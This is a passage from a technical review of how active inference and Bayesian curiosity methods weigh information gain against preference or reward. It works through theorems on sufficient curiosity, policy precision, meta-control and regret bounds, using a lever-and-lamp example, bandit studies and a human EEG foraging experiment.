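β I(x) − E( h(y) ),

and the agent makes the query with the highest score. I(x) is the expected information gain about some hidden quantity, y is the outcome, and h(y) is the agent's current estimate of the regret, meaning how far the outcome falls short of what the designer wants. Regret is never negative.

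With h set to zero, the rule becomes Bayesian experimental design, a method for choosing the most informative experiment. Without the information term, and with a suitable h, it reproduces standard methods of Bayesian optimisation, which are used to find the best input to an unknown function in few attempts. Besides setting β, the designer has to decide which hidden quantity the agent should be curious about and how to express regret. If the designer doesn't know the preferences and the agent must learn them by asking someone to compare outcomes, the rule has a second coefficient, for curiosity about the preferences.

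Li and colleagues tested different values of β on three simulated monitoring problems. The best fixed value was 0.1 when the agent had to locate the source of a plume well enough to send a response team. It was 0 in a similar problem where mistakes near some places were more serious than elsewhere, and 5 when the agent had to decide which of several suspected sources to repair on a limited budget.

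The zero is understandable because the agent in these problems already received credit for how much a measurement was expected to improve the eventual decision, so the other term included some of the value of information. In the second problem, an extra reward for information itself brought no benefit. In the third, the important sources were faint and the agent initially assigned them a low probability, so it did better by looking for longer than the expected improvement from the next measurement would justify. No single value of β was right for all three problems, so Li and colleagues let β vary during a task.

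### How much curiosity is sufficient

In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, the same four engineers ask how large β has to be for the agent to learn the truth and to perform well. They call their answer sufficient curiosity:

β ≥ the smallest value, over all queries x, of E( h(y) ) / I(x).

Multiplying both sides by I(x) turns the condition into a requirement that at least one available query has a score of zero or more. The agent picks the query with the highest score, so that query must also score at least zero. That query's expected regret is therefore no more than β times its expected information gain. Both of the paper's theorems depend on this inequality.

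The threshold depends on the units of regret. If β has to be at least 3 when regret is in dollars, it has to be at least 300 when the same regret is in cents. A sufficient β therefore converts information into whatever units the designer uses to measure regret, and β = 1 has no special status under this condition.

For the lever and the lamp, let regret be 0 when the agent gets a reward and c when it doesn't. Only the lamp can meet the condition, because the lever provides no information. The lamp has a regret of c and an information gain of 0.693, so at c = 2 the threshold is 2.89. The condition is stricter than necessary for this agent, which already prefers the lamp once β exceeds 2.31. Between 2.31 and 2.89, both scores are negative, but the lamp's is higher.

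The first theorem concerns learning. It has three assumptions:

1. *Finite initial uncertainty.* The agent considers a discrete set of hypotheses, and its prior over them has a finite entropy, H₀.
2. *Distinguishability.* At every query the agent makes, the wrong hypotheses predict more regret than the true one, by at least A on average.
3. *Sufficient curiosity.* β meets the threshold at every step.

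The expected probability that the agent still gives to wrong hypotheses is then at most ε after

T ≥ β H₀ / (A ε)

steps, where β is the largest value used and A the smallest. For eight equally likely hypotheses, H₀ is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. With β = 2, A = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2 × 2.08 / (0.1 × 0.05), or 832 steps. At β = 4 it is 1,664. A larger β weakens the guarantee, so the best one comes from the smallest β that still meets the threshold.

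The published proof does not quite establish this result. It bounds the average error over the 832 steps, which guarantees an error of 0.05 or less at some step but not necessarily at the last. The gap is easy to close, because the probability an agent assigns to the true hypothesis never falls on average if its model includes that hypothesis and it updates by Bayes' rule.

Closing a second gap in the proof loosens the bound more. The proof adds up the information gains and compares the total with the initial uncertainty. This comparison is valid if observations follow the agent's own forecast, which averages over all eight hypotheses, but real observations follow the true hypothesis. The forecast assigns any sequence of observations at least one eighth of the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it, so multiplying the bound by eight, from 832 steps to 6,656, is enough to make it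 hold. The factor would be larger for an agent that initially gave the true hypothesis a lower probability.

The distinguishability assumption is also stronger than its name suggests. It requires the agent to expect more regret from each query than the query will bring on average. It also measures differences between hypotheses by their regret rather than by what the agent would observe. One reading of the lamp would reveal with certainty which box holds the reward, but the reading has the same regret whichever box that is. So A is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that would read the lamp.

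Sufficient curiosity is also hard to maintain. It requires the expected regret of each query to be at most β times the information gain, and the agent cannot expect to gain more than H₀ in total. In the worked case, where β is 2 and H₀ is 2.08, total expected regret can therefore be at most 4.16. If every query has an expected regret of at least 0.1, a β of 2 cannot remain sufficient for more than 41 queries. After that, β would have to rise, because the agent would gain less and less information for the same regret. A constant β can be sufficient indefinitely only if the agent has queries with almost no expected regret.

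The second theorem concerns performance. It assumes that the unknown function comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have related values, and that observations have normally distributed noise. A change in the outcome may change the regret by at most L times as much. The agent's estimate h may differ from the true regret by at most B at each step, and β must again be sufficient. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after T queries is no more than

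β ρ + L( √ζ + √(2/π) ) √(C T ρ) + (the sum of B over all steps).

Here ρ is the most information that any T queries could provide, C depends on the noise, and ζ grows with T and with the confidence required. The authors describe this as bounded cumulative regret, but the bound rises with T. Regret per query shrinks towards zero only if ρ grows slowly enough and h becomes accurate. If h remains wrong by a constant amount, the bound rises in proportion to T. As in the first theorem, a larger β makes the bound worse.

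### What the experiments tuned

The experiments in *Curiosity is Knowledge* also show that curiosity can be too low or too high. In a simulation with six hidden states and four actions, only one of them informative, the agent failed to settle on the truth when β was too low or when the distinguishability assumption was false. In a search for the best of 200 points on a curve, the researchers tested β values of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6. Among the values that gave sufficient curiosity, the smallest gave the least regret.

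A more realistic test simulated chemical plumes in a field, with sensors that saturate at high concentrations. A saturated reading had a regret of 1 and any other reading 0, so β was the number of saturated readings the agent would accept to gain one nat of information. The agent's three tasks were to locate a source, estimate the wind and work out which of six sources were active. The readings were less informative about the unknown quantity with each task, so the agent needed a larger β. Beyond a certain point, increasing β made its estimates worse.

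In the last experiment, the agent placed energy resources in a power grid by adjusting 40 inputs, with β at 0.1, 1 or 10. Regret levelled off only if curiosity was sufficient, and a β larger than necessary led to more regret before it levelled off. When the agent's estimate of regret had a constant error, total regret kept growing roughly in a straight line. Each curve in the paper is an average over five runs. The authors say the experiments illustrate mechanisms and do not replace broad benchmarking. They also warn that the guarantees may fail if the agent's model is wrong, the world changes or the agent can observe only part of it.

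They advise starting with a moderate β, raising it if the information gain is consistently small, and stopping when the estimation error no longer falls. The designer can calculate that error in a simulation, where the plume's source is known. In a real field the source is unknown, so the designer has to choose β from simulations or from a judgement about how much a saturated sensor matters.

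## When the agent adjusts the number itself

A value of β tuned in simulation may work poorly if the real task differs from the simulation. Some researchers would rather have the agent set β itself. On this view, the balance between exploration and exploitation is a parameter, as the critics hold, but the agent infers it from experience, as it infers everything else.

### The precision of a policy

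In the oldest scheme of this kind, the agent adjusts the policy precision, γ. Friston and his co-authors claimed in 2015 that active inference replaces an ad hoc softmax setting with the agent's confidence in its policies, which the agent estimates by Bayesian inference.

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, set out the calculation. The agent treats γ as an unknown with a gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers. The modeller chooses its rate, b₀, and the average of the prior is 1/b₀. The agent then repeats four steps until the numbers settle:

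1. It sets γ to 1/b, starting with b = b₀.
2. It gives each policy a prior probability proportional to exp(−γG).
3. It gives each policy a posterior probability proportional to exp(−F − γG), where F is the variational free energy of the observations so far under that policy.
4. It computes a new b:

b = b₀ + (average G under the posterior) − (average G under the prior).

If the observations favour policies with a low G, b falls and γ rises, so the agent acts more decisively when the evidence suggests it is following a good plan. Friston and colleagues liken the difference in the last step to a reward prediction error and suggest that dopamine encodes precision.

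Before its first choice, the agent with the lever and the lamp has seen nothing that distinguishes the two policies, so F is the same for both. The posterior therefore equals the prior, b stays at b₀, and the agent makes its first choice with the precision the modeller set.

Later evidence can change γ, but only slightly. With b₀ = 1, c = 0.5 and the scores unchanged, γ rises from 1 to 1.14 if the agent sets off and sees that it is certainly heading for the lamp, and falls to 0.86 if it sees that it is heading for the lever. γ could not reach 8, because b would have to fall to 0.125, and b can fall by no more than the gap between the two scores, 0.293.

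Even a perfect estimate of γ would leave the better-scoring option where it was. These are the chances that the agent reads the lamp:

| Policy precision | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 29% |
| 8 | 91% | 0.07% |

Raising the precision γ makes the agent with weak preferences more likely to seek information and the agent with strong preferences less likely to. Raising γ therefore does not consistently shift agents from exploration to exploitation.

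### Random and directed exploration

At c = 2 and a precision γ of 1, the agent reads the lamp 29 per cent of the time, although the lever has the better score. Low precision produces this random, or undirected, exploration. If the agent can also do nothing and γ is 0.1, it pulls the lever 36 per cent of the time, reads the lamp 33 per cent and does nothing 31 per cent. Directed exploration depends on the information gain, and a higher precision makes it more reliable.

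Random exploration and information seeking also differ over time. In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, the precision of choice does not depend on how uncertain the agent is about the world, so learning does not by itself reduce random exploration. The rat that sought information about parameters tried the uncertain arm mostly in early trials, but agents that explored only at random showed no early preference for it.

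In that model the agent can infer γ, but in the simulations the modellers varied the prior on γ, with an average precision of 1/8 for the erratic agents and 8 for the precise ones. They therefore decided how much random exploration there would be.

### Profiles for different circumstances

The option the agent favours changes only if something alters the terms of G or adds to them. In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, Poschl (2025) gives the agent a small set of "value profiles", each containing a preference distribution, a policy precision and a policy prior (here, a fixed bias towards certain actions whatever their G). The modeller assigns a profile to each hidden context. The agent infers which context it is in and averages the profiles, weighted by its beliefs.

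Poschl's simulated task has two arms and a hint that correctly identifies the better arm 85 per cent of the time. In the volatile context, the arms give a reward 70 and 30 per cent of the time, and these probabilities swap every ten trials. In the stable context, the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent and do not swap. The volatile profile has a precision of 2 and a bias of 3 towards asking for a hint, while the stable profile has a precision of 4 and a bias of 0.5.

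These numbers would reverse the agent's choice between the lever and the lamp. At c = 2, the lever's score is 0.907 nats better than the lamp's. If the hint bias applies to the lamp, an agent sure that the context is volatile reads the lamp 77 per cent of the time, and one sure that the context is stable does so 4 per cent of the time. The agent becomes more likely to choose the lamp than the lever once it is about 73 per cent sure that the context is volatile.

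However, the bias is not curiosity. If the lamp were stuck on "left" and the agent knew it, the information gain from reading it would be zero, but the agent would still read it 45 per cent of the time in the volatile context.

Poschl compared the profile model with two simpler ones. One had a fixed precision. The other was entropy-driven, with

γ = γ_base / (1 + κH),

where H is the entropy of the agent's belief about which arm is better and κ is a constant. An agent of this kind acts more randomly when it is unsure. Poschl generated choices from each model, fitted all three to them and scored the fits by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better:

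| Model that generated the choices | Fixed precision | Entropy-driven | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision | 9.0 | 17.1 | 52.9 |
| Entropy-driven | 10.1 | 17.4 | 51.7 |
| Profiles | 180.7 | 161.7 | 72.8 |

The profile model fitted best only on data generated by switching profiles, so its better fit was not due to flexibility alone. The fixed model fitted better than the entropy-driven model even on data the entropy-driven model had generated. An observer of this task could therefore recognise an agent that switches profiles but would have trouble recognising one that adjusts its precision to its uncertainty.

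In the fitted profile model, the agent asked for hints on about 64 per cent of volatile trials and 25 per cent of stable ones, with a precision of 5 in both. Poschl infers that the agent adapts in this task through its policy prior rather than through γ. The fitting procedure weakens this inference. It allowed only precisions of 1, 2.5 and 5, so it could not have recovered the true values of 2 and 4, and it chose the highest value for both profiles. It also applied one multiplier to both hint biases, which kept them at a ratio of six to one whatever the data. Poschl did not test the model on human or animal choices, and left the question of how an agent could learn its profiles to future work.

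### Learning when to explore

In another scheme, the agent learns from its results which way of behaving suits each context. In Marković, Goschke and Kiebel (2020), *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference over a hierarchy*, the agent plays rounds of five trials. In each trial it picks one of four options, which may yield a red point, a blue point or nothing, and it earns a reward only if it finishes the round with at least four points of one colour. There are six hidden contexts in three pairs. The two contexts in a pair differ only in the fourth option, which always gives a point in one and never in the other.

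Suppose the agent knows the pair but not which of its two contexts it is in. The best familiar option gives the right colour 80 per cent of the time, so an agent that sticks with it succeeds in 74 per cent of rounds. Testing the fourth option first guarantees success in one context but lowers the chance of success to 41 per cent in the other. If the two contexts are equally likely, the average is 70 per cent, so testing is not worthwhile for a single round. But each context lasts for five rounds, and an agent that tests once at the start and remembers the result would succeed in about 84 per cent of them.

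The agent in the model has two levels. The lower level chooses options, while the upper level holds beliefs about the context and how long it will last. The upper level also selects a mode of behaviour for the coming round, called a "meta-control state", which changes the lower level's prior over policies. With practice, the agent learns how often each mode leads to success in each context. It can then avoid exploring even when it knows exploring would be very informative, or change its mode because it expects the context to change. Marković and colleagues describe this as an agent that infers how to modulate its own preferences. The policy precision remains a free parameter.

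This is the best case for the middle position, because the agent learns from experience when gathering information is useful. It can learn this because the upper level has its own outcome, success or failure, and a preference for success. The agent must also decide at the upper level whether to try an unfamiliar mode to find out how well it works, and that decision again depends on how strongly the agent prefers success to information.

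### Preferences and coefficients that follow the data

An agent could instead learn its preferences. Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2021) note in *Branching Time Active Inference* that modellers usually specify the preference distribution in advance, but that an agent can also learn it with a Dirichlet prior, an idea they credit to Sajid and others. A Dirichlet prior amounts to a set of counts. In the simplest version, the agent adds one to an outcome's count whenever that outcome occurs, and prefers outcomes in proportion to their counts.

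If the agent starts with a count of 1 for each of the four outcomes, it has no preferences, and the lamp leads the lever by the 0.693 nats of information the lamp provides. If it then reads the lamp ten times, with fresh boxes each time, and sees "left" and "right" five times each, the lamp's lead grows to 2.48 nats. If someone instead makes it pull the lever ten times and it receives eight rewards, the lever leads by 1.28 nats. The lever's odds and the lamp's information are the same in both histories, so the results differ only because the agent has come to prefer the outcomes it is used to.

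The starting counts determine how quickly this happens. If each outcome started with a count of 100 instead of 1, the same ten pulls would leave the lamp ahead by 0.63 nats. The modeller still sets how easily experience changes the preferences, though no longer the preferences themselves.

The curiosity coefficient β could also depend on the data. Li and colleagues let β vary during a task, and one could adapt the entropy-driven rule by setting β to 1 + κH, so that the agent values information more when it is less certain. Before the agent reads the lamp, H, its uncertainty about the boxes, is 0.693 nats. At c = 2, it prefers the lamp only if β is above 2.31. With κ = 1 the rule gives 1.69 and the agent pulls the lever, while with κ = 2 it gives 2.39 and the agent reads the lamp. Since the data fix H at the same value in both cases, the choice depends on κ.

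Keeping β at the smallest value that counts as sufficient curiosity would avoid κ, but that value depends on the units of regret. Rules based on counting visits also need a constant. Champion and colleagues use one when their planner decides which imagined future to examine next. A branch receives a bonus of

C √( ln n / m ),

where n is the number of visits to the point from which it starts and m the number of visits to the branch itself. At n = 100, the bonus falls from 0.68C after ten visits to 0.30C after fifty. The visits determine how fast it shrinks, but the designer chooses C.

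### Sharper senses or stronger preferences

An agent can also respond to its circumstances by changing how much it learns from its senses. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) compares this with changing the agent's preferences. The simulated agent lives on a six-by-six grid with one tile of food and one of water. It dies if its hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen becomes too great. Drinking takes it under water, where it loses oxygen.

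One intervention changed sensory precision, the reliability of a signal. Normally each of the three bodily senses was right 65 per cent of the time. The intervention raised this to 90 per cent for the need the agent believed most urgent and lowered it to 52.5 per cent for the other two. The other intervention raised the preferences for food and water as the agent's estimated hunger and thirst grew. Policy precision, which is different from sensory precision, was 1 throughout.

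On 11 layouts, with eight runs of each, the agent survived for the following shares of an episode:

| Sensory precision | Preferences | Share survived |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Fixed | 56% |
| Follows need | Fixed | 83% |
| Uniform | Follow need | 67% |
| Follows need | Follow need | 94% |

The gain from reweighting preferences alone is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 27. Grimbly and colleagues split the layouts after seeing the results and found that reweighting raised performance by 36 points on the five where the ordinary agent struggled and lowered it by 11 points on the other six. They suggested that reweighting commits the agent too heavily to one need, which helps when the agent is failing and does harm when it is coping.

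They then tested this pattern on 72 new layouts, with the analysis fixed in advance, and it did not recur. Averaged over agents with and without the sensory intervention, reweighting made almost no difference to survival on the 24 hardest layouts and raised it by 19 points on the 24 easiest. The difficulty ranking was rough because 51 layouts tied on the measure used to rank them. Across all 72, reweighting raised survival by 8 points on average, and the two interventions together helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. Adjusting preferences to need therefore helped on average, but this evidence is not enough to predict where it will help.

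Reweighting also led the agent to encounter fewer levels of hunger, thirst and oxygen, so it learned less about its body as a whole, though slightly more about the levels it did encounter. None of the agents sought information about parameters, so they learned only as a by-product of acting to survive.

Sensory precision can affect the choice between options too. If the lamp were right only nine times in ten, a reading would provide 0.368 nats, and the agent would prefer the reading to the lever only if c were below 0.46. But an agent that wrongly believes its lamp is infallible will eventually open an empty box and see that it was mistaken, whereas no observation could show in the same way that its c was wrong.

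The reweighting rule illustrates the problem. It normally gives food and water log preferences between 5 and 15, against −1 for an empty tile. Each bodily sense has six possible readings, so the three together can provide at most 5.4 nats of information in one step, which is less than the smallest gap in preference between food and an empty tile. If the modellers had divided the preferences by ten, the agent would have inferred the same hunger from the same signals but given it much less weight relative to information.

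### Whether inferring the number derives it

To infer β from experience, an agent would need observations that are more probable under one value of β than another. Bayes' rule for an action a and the observation o that follows it gives

P(β | o, a) ∝ P(o | a) × P(a | β) × P(β).

The lamp's signal depends on which box holds the reward and whether the agent looks, but not on how much the agent values looking. The factor P(o | a) is therefore the same for every β and does not affect the answer, which depends only on the prior and the agent's own action.

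Suppose the agent thinks its β is equally likely to be 1 or 4, with c = 2 and a precision of 1. It would have a 29 per cent chance of reading the lamp if β is 1, and a 76 per cent chance if β is 4. If it finds that it has read the lamp, it should raise its probability for β = 4 from 50 to 73 per cent. With fresh boxes, the chance that it reads the lamp next time then rises from 53 to 63 per cent. The agent has become more curious because it learned how curious it was, but it has not learned whether the reading was worth the reward it gave up. The update for γ has a similar limit, because it responds to evidence about which policies the agent is following and does not change the relative weights in G.

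Meta-control avoids this problem by adding an outcome that depends on the mode of behaviour: success in the round. But the agent then values information by its effect on success, and someone has defined success and set how strongly the agent prefers it. A third level that inferred that preference would need its own outcome and prior, so adding levels moves the unexplained number higher up without removing it.

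A defender may reply that the chain of priors need not end with a designer. In ordinary hierarchical statistics, a high-level prior matters less as data accumulate, and an agent that met many contexts could learn most of its modes this way. Poschl suggests that reward feedback could tune the profiles. In animals, evolution could supply what learning does not, because those that explored too little or too much left fewer offspring, and later generations inherited a workable balance that no designer chose.

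Evolution could set the number in animals without a person choosing it, but that would not show that the number follows from minimising surprise. Data weaken a prior only if they are relevant to the quantity it describes, and experience is relevant to the value of information only through some further measure, such as reward or number of offspring. An engineer who bred simulated agents to imitate evolution would have to specify that measure as a fitness function. Evolution could also produce different balances between exploration and exploitation in changeable and stable habitats, even if animals in both chose actions using the same formula for G.

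## Whether there is a correct balance to derive

The founders of active inference say that one nat of information is worth one nat of preference, while critics say that someone has to set the relative weight of the two. An agent that wants only reward can instead value information by working out how much reward it will bring.

Suppose the agent with the lever and the lamp has T steps instead of one. The reward is in the same box throughout, and the box refills after every step. An agent that pulls the lever every time earns 0.8T rewards on average. An agent that reads the lamp first earns nothing at that step and a certain reward at every later step, or T − 1 in all. The lamp is better when

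T − 1 > 0.8T,

which means when T is greater than 5. With five steps, both plans earn four rewards. With six, the lamp earns 5 and the lever 4.8. The preference scale c has no effect on the result, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes both sides equally.

### What a nat can earn

The plan with the highest expected total reward, counting what the agent will learn on the way, is the Bayes-optimal policy. To find it, a planner treats the agent's belief b as its position in the problem. Each action brings some expected reward at once, and each observation that may follow moves the agent to a new belief b′, from which it chooses again:

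V(b) = the highest value, over all actions, of ( expected reward now + average V(b′) ).

The formula has no term for information gain. Reading the lamp has value because the agent can earn more with the resulting belief. After the first step, an agent that has read the lamp earns 1 reward a step and an agent that hasn't earns 0.8, so reading it is worth 0.2(T − 1) rewards. Dividing by 0.693 gives the value of a nat, which is zero when T is 1, 1.44 rewards when T is 6, and 28.6 rewards when T is 100.

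Under the one-step expected free energy (G), a nat of information is worth 1/c rewards, whatever T is. At c = 0.5, the agent reads the lamp even on its last step, when it can no longer use the information. At c = 2, it pulls the lever even with 100 steps left, and earns 80 rewards instead of 99. To match the Bayes-optimal policy at every T, somebody would have to reset c to 3.47/(T − 1).

The value of a nat also depends on the agent's alternatives and on what the information is about. If the lever paid 95 per cent of the time, the agent should read the lamp only when more than 20 steps are left. If the lamp also revealed the colour of the box's lining, with two colours equally likely, a reading would provide 1.386 nats instead of 0.693 but earn nothing extra.

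For an agent that maximises only reward, then, one can derive a correct balance, and that balance does not assign information a fixed value. Someone still has to choose how many steps count. If the task has no fixed end, designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward's value by a factor δ for each step of delay. Pulling the lever for ever is then worth 0.8/(1 − δ), and reading the lamp first is worth δ/(1 − δ), so the agent should read the lamp if δ is above 0.8. Unlike c, δ also affects choices with nothing to learn, such as one reward now or two in ten steps' time, so an observer can measure δ without assuming anything about the agent's curiosity.

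The benchmark is limited in two ways. First, exact planning is rarely feasible, because the number of beliefs the agent might reach multiplies with every step. Marković and colleagues note in their bandit study that once present choices affect later ones, nobody can derive the optimal solution except in trivial problems. An information bonus can substitute for planning and take less computation, and its weight is then right to the extent that the agent behaves as a full planner would. Second, the benchmark treats knowledge only as a means. If a designer wants a robot to map a cave for the sake of the map, the right amount of exploration depends on how much the designer values the map, which cannot be calculated from other rewards.

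### Information gain as a substitute for planning

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes G as given and asks how far an agent that minimises it falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with hidden states.) Wei first rewrites the search for the lowest G as a decision problem over beliefs, in the same form as the one above. The two problems differ in two ways. In the rewritten problem, the reward at each step includes the information gain. The agent's belief also changes from step to step as though no observation would arrive, because the standard scheme scores fixed action sequences using forecasts made at the start.

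Both differences affect whether the agent reads the lamp. Suppose the plan is to read the lamp, then open the left box every time. By the second step the agent would know which box to open, but the forecast made at the start still gives the left box even odds, so each opening adds only 0.5c. Each opening also adds 0.693 nats, as if the lamp had revealed nothing. If ln Z is left out and higher scores are better, the plan scores 0.693T + 0.5c(T − 1), and the lever scores 0.8cT. At c = 2, the agent reads the lamp if it has at least 11 steps. If c is above 2.31, it never reads the lamp, however many steps it has.

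The standard scheme therefore undervalues the lamp as a means to reward, and the credit for information partly offsets this. At c = 1.733 the two errors cancel, and the agent reads the lamp from T = 6 onwards, as the Bayes-optimal policy does. This fits Wei's conclusion that an agent minimising G will follow the Bayes-optimal policy if its preferences have a suitable scale. But the suitable scale would be 1.540 if the lever gave a reward nine times in ten. A designer who could work out the suitable scale would already know when the agent should read the lamp.

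Wei's main theorem compares two agents with the Bayes-optimal one. The first, a naive agent, wants the same rewards but plans as if it would never observe anything. The second is the active inference agent, which plans in the same way but adds information gain to its reward. Both do observe and update their beliefs when they act. The theorem puts these upper limits on how much discounted reward each agent loses:

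naive agent: A/(1 − δ) + (C + 1) δ R I/(1 − δ)²

active inference agent: the same, minus (C + 1) I/(1 − δ)

Here I is the average information gain along the Bayes-optimal agent's path, and R is the largest absolute reward. A measures how poorly the naive agent would rate the Bayes-optimal agent's choices. C is an upper bound on how much more often the other agents reach any given belief and action than the Bayes-optimal agent does.

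The reduction is small when the agent looks far ahead. It is a fraction (1 − δ)/(δR) of the term with I, or about 1 per cent when δ is 0.99 and R is 1. The same reasoning seems to favour a larger bonus, since doubling the information gain would double the reduction as long as the preferences still kept the agent on its task. So the theorem supports including some information bonus but doesn't explain why its weight should be one.

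It also needs strong assumptions. The preferences must make an observation add more to pragmatic value than the information gain it uses up. The active inference agent must do no worse than the naive one on the term with A. Every action by any of the agents must also provide at least 2 nats of information, which requires at least eight possible results. The lamp provides 0.693 nats and the lever none. Wei calls these assumptions conservative and explains that the last is partly a mathematical convenience, since it allows the proof to subtract the information gain directly from the loss. Even if all the assumptions hold, a lower ceiling on one agent's loss does not prove that this agent loses less.

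Wei presents the theorem as the first regret bound for active inference agents in reward-seeking tasks. Two years later, *Curiosity is Knowledge* also claimed the first theoretical guarantee for agents that minimise G, but its theorems do not compare the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy.

The advice on specifying objectives follows from the same analysis. In Sophisticated Inference, the recursive version of active inference, the agent does anticipate what it will learn. Its pragmatic value therefore already includes the full benefit of a reading, and adding information gain counts that benefit twice. Wei warns that unless the preferences are sharp enough, the agent may collect information at the expense of its task. A Bayes-optimal agent expects to do better the more certain it is, whereas information gain is highest when the agent is least certain. An agent with even odds on the boxes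 gains 0.693 nats from the lamp, while one that is already 90 per cent sure gains only 0.325, even though it is more likely to get the reward.

Wei ends by suggesting that "Bayes optimal" need not mean optimal for reward, and could also cover gaining as much information, or visiting as many states, as possible. A defender of G can reject the benchmark on this basis, but then needs another reason to weight reward and information equally, nat for nat, because being optimal at each separately does not determine how to trade one against the other.

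### When preferences are very strong

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid, Friston and colleagues (2023) proved under what conditions active inference agrees with reward maximisation. Their standard is Bellman optimality. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman optimal if no other rule earns more expected reward from any state at any time. A planner can find such a rule by backward induction. It works out the best action for every possible state at the last step, then at the step before, given what it would do next, and so on back to the present.

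They make the preference distribution proportional to the exponential of reward times a sharpness parameter, which has the role of c, and let that parameter grow without limit. The agent must also know how its actions change the world, and its inference must be exact. Under these conditions they prove the following:

- The standard scheme is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general beyond that. It adds up the scores of all the action sequences that begin with a given action, including sequences that the agent would abandon once it saw where it was.
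- The recursive scheme is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps, because in this limit it is the same procedure as backward induction.
- If several plans earn the same reward, the agent picks the one that keeps its future states most varied, less the ambiguity of what it will observe there.

Da Costa and colleagues extend the argument to hidden states, and the lamp illustrates the result. For the recursive agent, reading the lamp and then opening the right box scores 0.693 + c(T − 1), again leaving out ln Z. The lever scores 0.8cT. The table gives the preference scales at which each kind of agent reads the lamp first, if it always picks the plan with the best score:

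| Steps left | One-step G | G over fixed sequences | Recursive G | Most expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c below 0.866 | c below 0.866 | c below 0.866 | never |
| 3 | c below 0.866 | c below 1.485 | c below 1.733 | never |
| 5 | c below 0.866 | c below 1.733 | any c | tie |
| 6 | c below 0.866 | c below 1.808 | any c | any c |
| 100 | c below 0.866 | c below 2.273 | any c | any c |

With six or more steps, the recursive agent and the reward maximiser agree at every c. With fewer than five, the recursive agent reads the lamp too readily if c is low, and raising c corrects this. At five steps, the plans tie on reward, so the information term determines the choice, consistent with the theorem. The agent that scores fixed sequences does worse when c is raised, because only the information credit made up for its poor planning.

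The theorem therefore does not support a fixed exchange rate between exploration and exploitation. The recursive agent becomes optimal as the weight of its information term shrinks until the term only breaks ties, and its useful exploration comes from planning ahead. Da Costa and colleagues write that a modeller can adjust the balance by changing the agent's preferences. They also write that, intuitively, it is always best to explore first and exploit afterwards. This is wrong for an agent that has only three steps and already has a good lever.

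### Regret on bandits

The bandit study by Marković and colleagues shows how a one-step agent fares when nobody adjusts its preference scale to the time available. Their approximate version of G gives each option the score

c × (estimated chance of reward) + 1/(2n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, plus two for its prior. (They write the log preferences as λ for reward and −λ for none, so c is 2λ.) The agent chooses the option with the highest score. Nothing in the score refers to how many trials remain.

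They compared it with two established methods. Bayesian UCB scores each option by an optimistic estimate of its value, and the degree of optimism increases over trials. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a random value for each option from the agent's beliefs, replaces any value below that option's average with the average, and picks the option with the highest result. They measured regret, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

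When the best option stayed the same, active inference with c = 0.2 had the lowest regret at first. With ten options it stayed ahead for up to about 10,000 trials, after which its regret grew faster than the logarithm of the number of trials. Some of the 1,000 simulated agents had settled on a wrong option, and a few such agents are enough to raise the average. Suppose the best of ten options pays 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Between trial 10,000 and trial 100,000, the best possible method adds about 104 rewards to its regret, while an agent stuck on a wrong option adds 9,000. If 2 per cent of agents are stuck, they add 180 to the average.

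Marković and colleagues had expected active inference to do better than this. They found that the best preference scale falls as the number of trials grows, as the Bayes-optimal benchmark would suggest, since information is worth more when the agent has longer to use it. They then tried two adaptive scales, one that decayed over time and one that the agent inferred from a prior, but neither gave the growth in regret they wanted. They conclude that the relationship is not simple and needs theoretical analysis.

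In the other problem, the best option changed without warning, on average once every 25 to 200 trials. Here the best scale did not depend on the total number of trials, presumably because information is useful only until the next change. With c = 1 and the best option fixed at ten percentage points above the rest, active inference had lower regret than both rivals for every number of options and every rate of change. Its lead shrank with more options or more frequent changes. But when the researchers drew new payout rates at random after each change, its lead grew as the problem got harder. In the easiest of these problems, Bayesian UCB beat the approximate version of active inference and matched the exact one.

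These are good results for an agent that looks only one step ahead, but they depended on tuning. The researchers chose c by inspecting regret curves for the same kinds of problem, and the rival methods had no comparable setting. They acknowledge that the sensitivity to c could be considered a limitation.

### Apples in a forest

People might balance exploration and exploitation as G describes, whatever the correct balance is for a machine. Da Costa and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether people maximise reward, minimise G or do something else. They cite evidence that people explore both at random and in a directed way, and that they keep their options open. They also point out that this behaviour is consistent with maximising reward, because exploring usually brings more reward later. Directed exploration is therefore weak evidence that people minimise G.

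*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* compares the two kinds of theory directly. Twenty-five people played 120 rounds of an apple-collecting game while researchers recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). In each round, the player chose between a safe path, which always gave six apples, and a risky path, which gave 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Whether the risky path tended to give more or fewer apples was set at random each round. In some rounds, the player could first give a ranger one apple to learn which kind of round it was. Players earned more money for collecting more apples.

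The game has a separate action for reducing each of the two kinds of uncertainty that G distinguishes. Asking the ranger reveals whether the path is generous today, which is a hidden state, and the researchers call this reducing variability. Taking the risky path teaches the player how much a generous or mean path tends to give, which is a parameter, and they call this reducing novelty.

Players usually asked the ranger. When they did not know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often. In generous rounds they almost always took the risky path. In mean rounds they tried the risky path at first and later mostly took the safe one. They occasionally returned to the risky path, which the fitted model did not reproduce. The researchers suggest that players had begun to forget what that path was like and wanted to check.

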